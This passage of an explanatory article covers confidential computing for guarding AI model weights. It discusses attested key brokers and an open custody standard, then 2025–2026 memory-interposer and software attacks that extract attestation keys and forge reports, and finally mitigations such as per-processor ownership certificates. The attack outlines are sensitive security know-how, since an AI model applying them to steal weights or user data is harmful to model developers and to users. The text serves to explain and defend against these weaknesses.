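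A CPU's report normally covers only the software that was present when the virtual machine started. In a cluster, programs often arrive later, so the report could be the same for a harmless program and one designed to steal weights. Confidential AI therefore also identifies each program and the options it starts with. The broker refuses the key if the approved program starts with different options, since an option might, for example, make the program write readable weights to disk.

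In September 2026, the company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for this kind of arrangement. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that a model's developer signs a list of conditions for decrypting the weights. When a program asks a key broker for the weights' key, the broker checks attestation reports from the CPU and, if the conditions require it, the GPU. It also checks that the certificates behind these reports have not been revoked.

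OPAQUE says it tested the exchange on an H100 and on Intel and AMD servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. The public demonstration tests much less, because it runs the broker and the program that wants the weights as one ordinary Python process, with made-up attestation reports and a placeholder instead of a real key. The accompanying suite of 91 tests also uses made-up certificates and skips the cryptographic check of the GPU. Passing all 91 tests shows that the software follows the standard's rules, but gives no evidence that the hardware is secure.

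The standard lets developers withdraw access, which stops the broker from releasing the key again but can't remove a copy of the weights that someone has already made. The broker also can't tell a genuine report from one signed with a stolen attestation key. OPAQUE acknowledges this limit and refers to published research on physical attacks.

### The physical attacks of 2025

Three attacks published in 2025 exploit the way server CPUs encrypt main memory. If a program writes the same data to the same address twice, the encrypted result is the same both times. If a program stores either 0 or 1 at an address, for example, an observer sees only two encrypted values there, and once she works out which is which, she can read every later one. An earlier version of Intel's SGX for personal computers avoided this by encrypting data differently on every write. Intel dropped this protection when it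 extended SGX to servers with much more memory.

To see the encrypted values, an attacker opens the server and puts a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a memory module and its slot. Intel explains that researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University used one in WireTap to build a dictionary of encrypted values and their meanings. Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, puts the cost at about 1,000 dollars.

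Researchers from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed the Battering RAM attack. It uses an interposer that, according to KU Leuven, costs less than 50 euros. The interposer makes two addresses point to the same place in memory, which lets an attacker read and change data protected by SGX. According to Keysight, the attack can also falsify the attestation of a virtual machine protected by AMD's SEV-SNP.

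Both attacks worked only on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extends WireTap's method to the newer DDR5 and reports that hobbyists could build the equipment from second-hand parts for less than 1,000 dollars, compared with an earlier estimate of 170,000. The attacker must also control the server's operating system (Schneier, 2025, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*), which the server's owner can do.

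TEE.fail extracts the key that an Intel processor uses to certify its attestation reports. Chuang and colleagues took one from a server that Intel's checks rated as trusted and fully up to date, which let them forge reports for both SGX and TDX. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, they extracted a program's signing keys from a protected virtual machine, even though AMD had added a feature that hides encrypted memory from other software.

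The attackers passed Nvidia's attestation check without breaking an Nvidia GPU. They forged the CPU's attestation, then presented a genuine GPU report from another computer as their own. This let them run a program for chatting with a language model without any TEE protection. A GPU report shows only that a genuine GPU signed it. The remote user relies on the virtual machine to confirm that this GPU is doing the work, and can't trust that confirmation if the CPU report is forged.

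### How the manufacturers replied

Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) says that the company's technology is still not meant to withstand attacks of this type. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position and says that AMD plans no countermeasures. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has indicated it can't change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update, and they expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

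Intel and AMD had excluded these attacks before 2025, but descriptions of the technology can suggest otherwise. Asad and Grunseid, for example, list people with physical access among those who could read unprotected data, and say that confidential computing closes this gap. They assume this protection works and test only how confidential computing affects speed.

Some attacks don't require physical access to the hardware. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (May 2026) describes how to extract the root secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan processors using software alone. It also describes Fabricked, an attack that gets around SEV-SNP by changing how the processor routes data during startup. An attacker who controls a server's software remotely might be able to use such methods.

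### What a forged report means for a remote user

Before sending its letters to a TEE on a stranger's machine, a hospital requests an attestation report. An attacker with a stolen attestation key can forge this report, using the hospital's random number and the approved program's hash but her own public key. The signature is valid, so the hospital can't detect the forgery. It encrypts the letters with the attacker's public key, and she can decrypt them.

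A key broker has the same problem, but the consequences can last longer, because the key to a private model gives the attacker the complete weights rather than one hospital's letters. After a single physical attack, she can sign forged reports on any computer.

A network can limit the damage by encrypting each shard with a different key. Secret Network, a blockchain that used SGX to keep its data private, instead shared one master key among all the machines that checked its transactions. Chuang and colleagues showed that extracting a secret from one of these machines exposed the data of the whole network.

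Separate keys help only if the attacker can't claim all the shards. With a stolen attestation key, she could pose as a different machine for each shard. But her forged reports would still depend on the certificate of the processor she took the key from, which contains that processor's unique number. A network could therefore give each processor only one shard and never a different one later. An attacker would then need the keys of eight processors to collect eight shards. A Sybil attack would still be possible, though more expensive than in a network where new identities are free, and prompts would still be exposed wherever she held the first layers.

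### Proving who holds the machine

Chuang and colleagues argue that manufacturers designed server TEEs for data centres, where the operator keeps intruders away from the hardware. Many blockchain projects instead used them to avoid trusting the operator. In some of these networks, anyone can add a machine from any location by presenting a valid attestation. A network of volunteers running a language model would have the same weakness, because its TEEs would have to keep out the volunteers who have the machines at home.

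Users could check who is responsible for a machine in several ways. AMD already offers cloud companies attestation keys that identify the company, and Intel has proposed certificates signed by a machine's owner. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a way to prove that a protected virtual machine runs in a known data centre, using a separate security component called a TPM. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) reports that the TPM adds about 300 to 550 milliseconds to a check.

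Sakurai proposes a simpler method that works with Intel, AMD and Arm processors. An organisation reads the unique number of every processor it owns and signs a certificate for it. A user then compares the number in the certificate with the one in the attestation report. An attacker who copies the organisation's public certificate fails this check because her processor has a different number. In tests on Intel processors, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds. The organisation can also revoke a certificate without waiting for the manufacturer.

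This method assumes that nobody has attacked the processor, either before or while the organisation was responsible for it. If a previous owner extracted the attestation key before selling the server, she could forge reports that match the new owner's certificate. Sakurai suggests that organisations reset the relevant keys before using a machine.

These checks could help a group of hospitals or cloud companies run a model together, since each could vouch for the machines in its own guarded rooms. They don't help an open network accept a volunteer's home computer, because a certificate signed by the volunteer would only confirm that the computer belongs to someone the user has no reason to trust.
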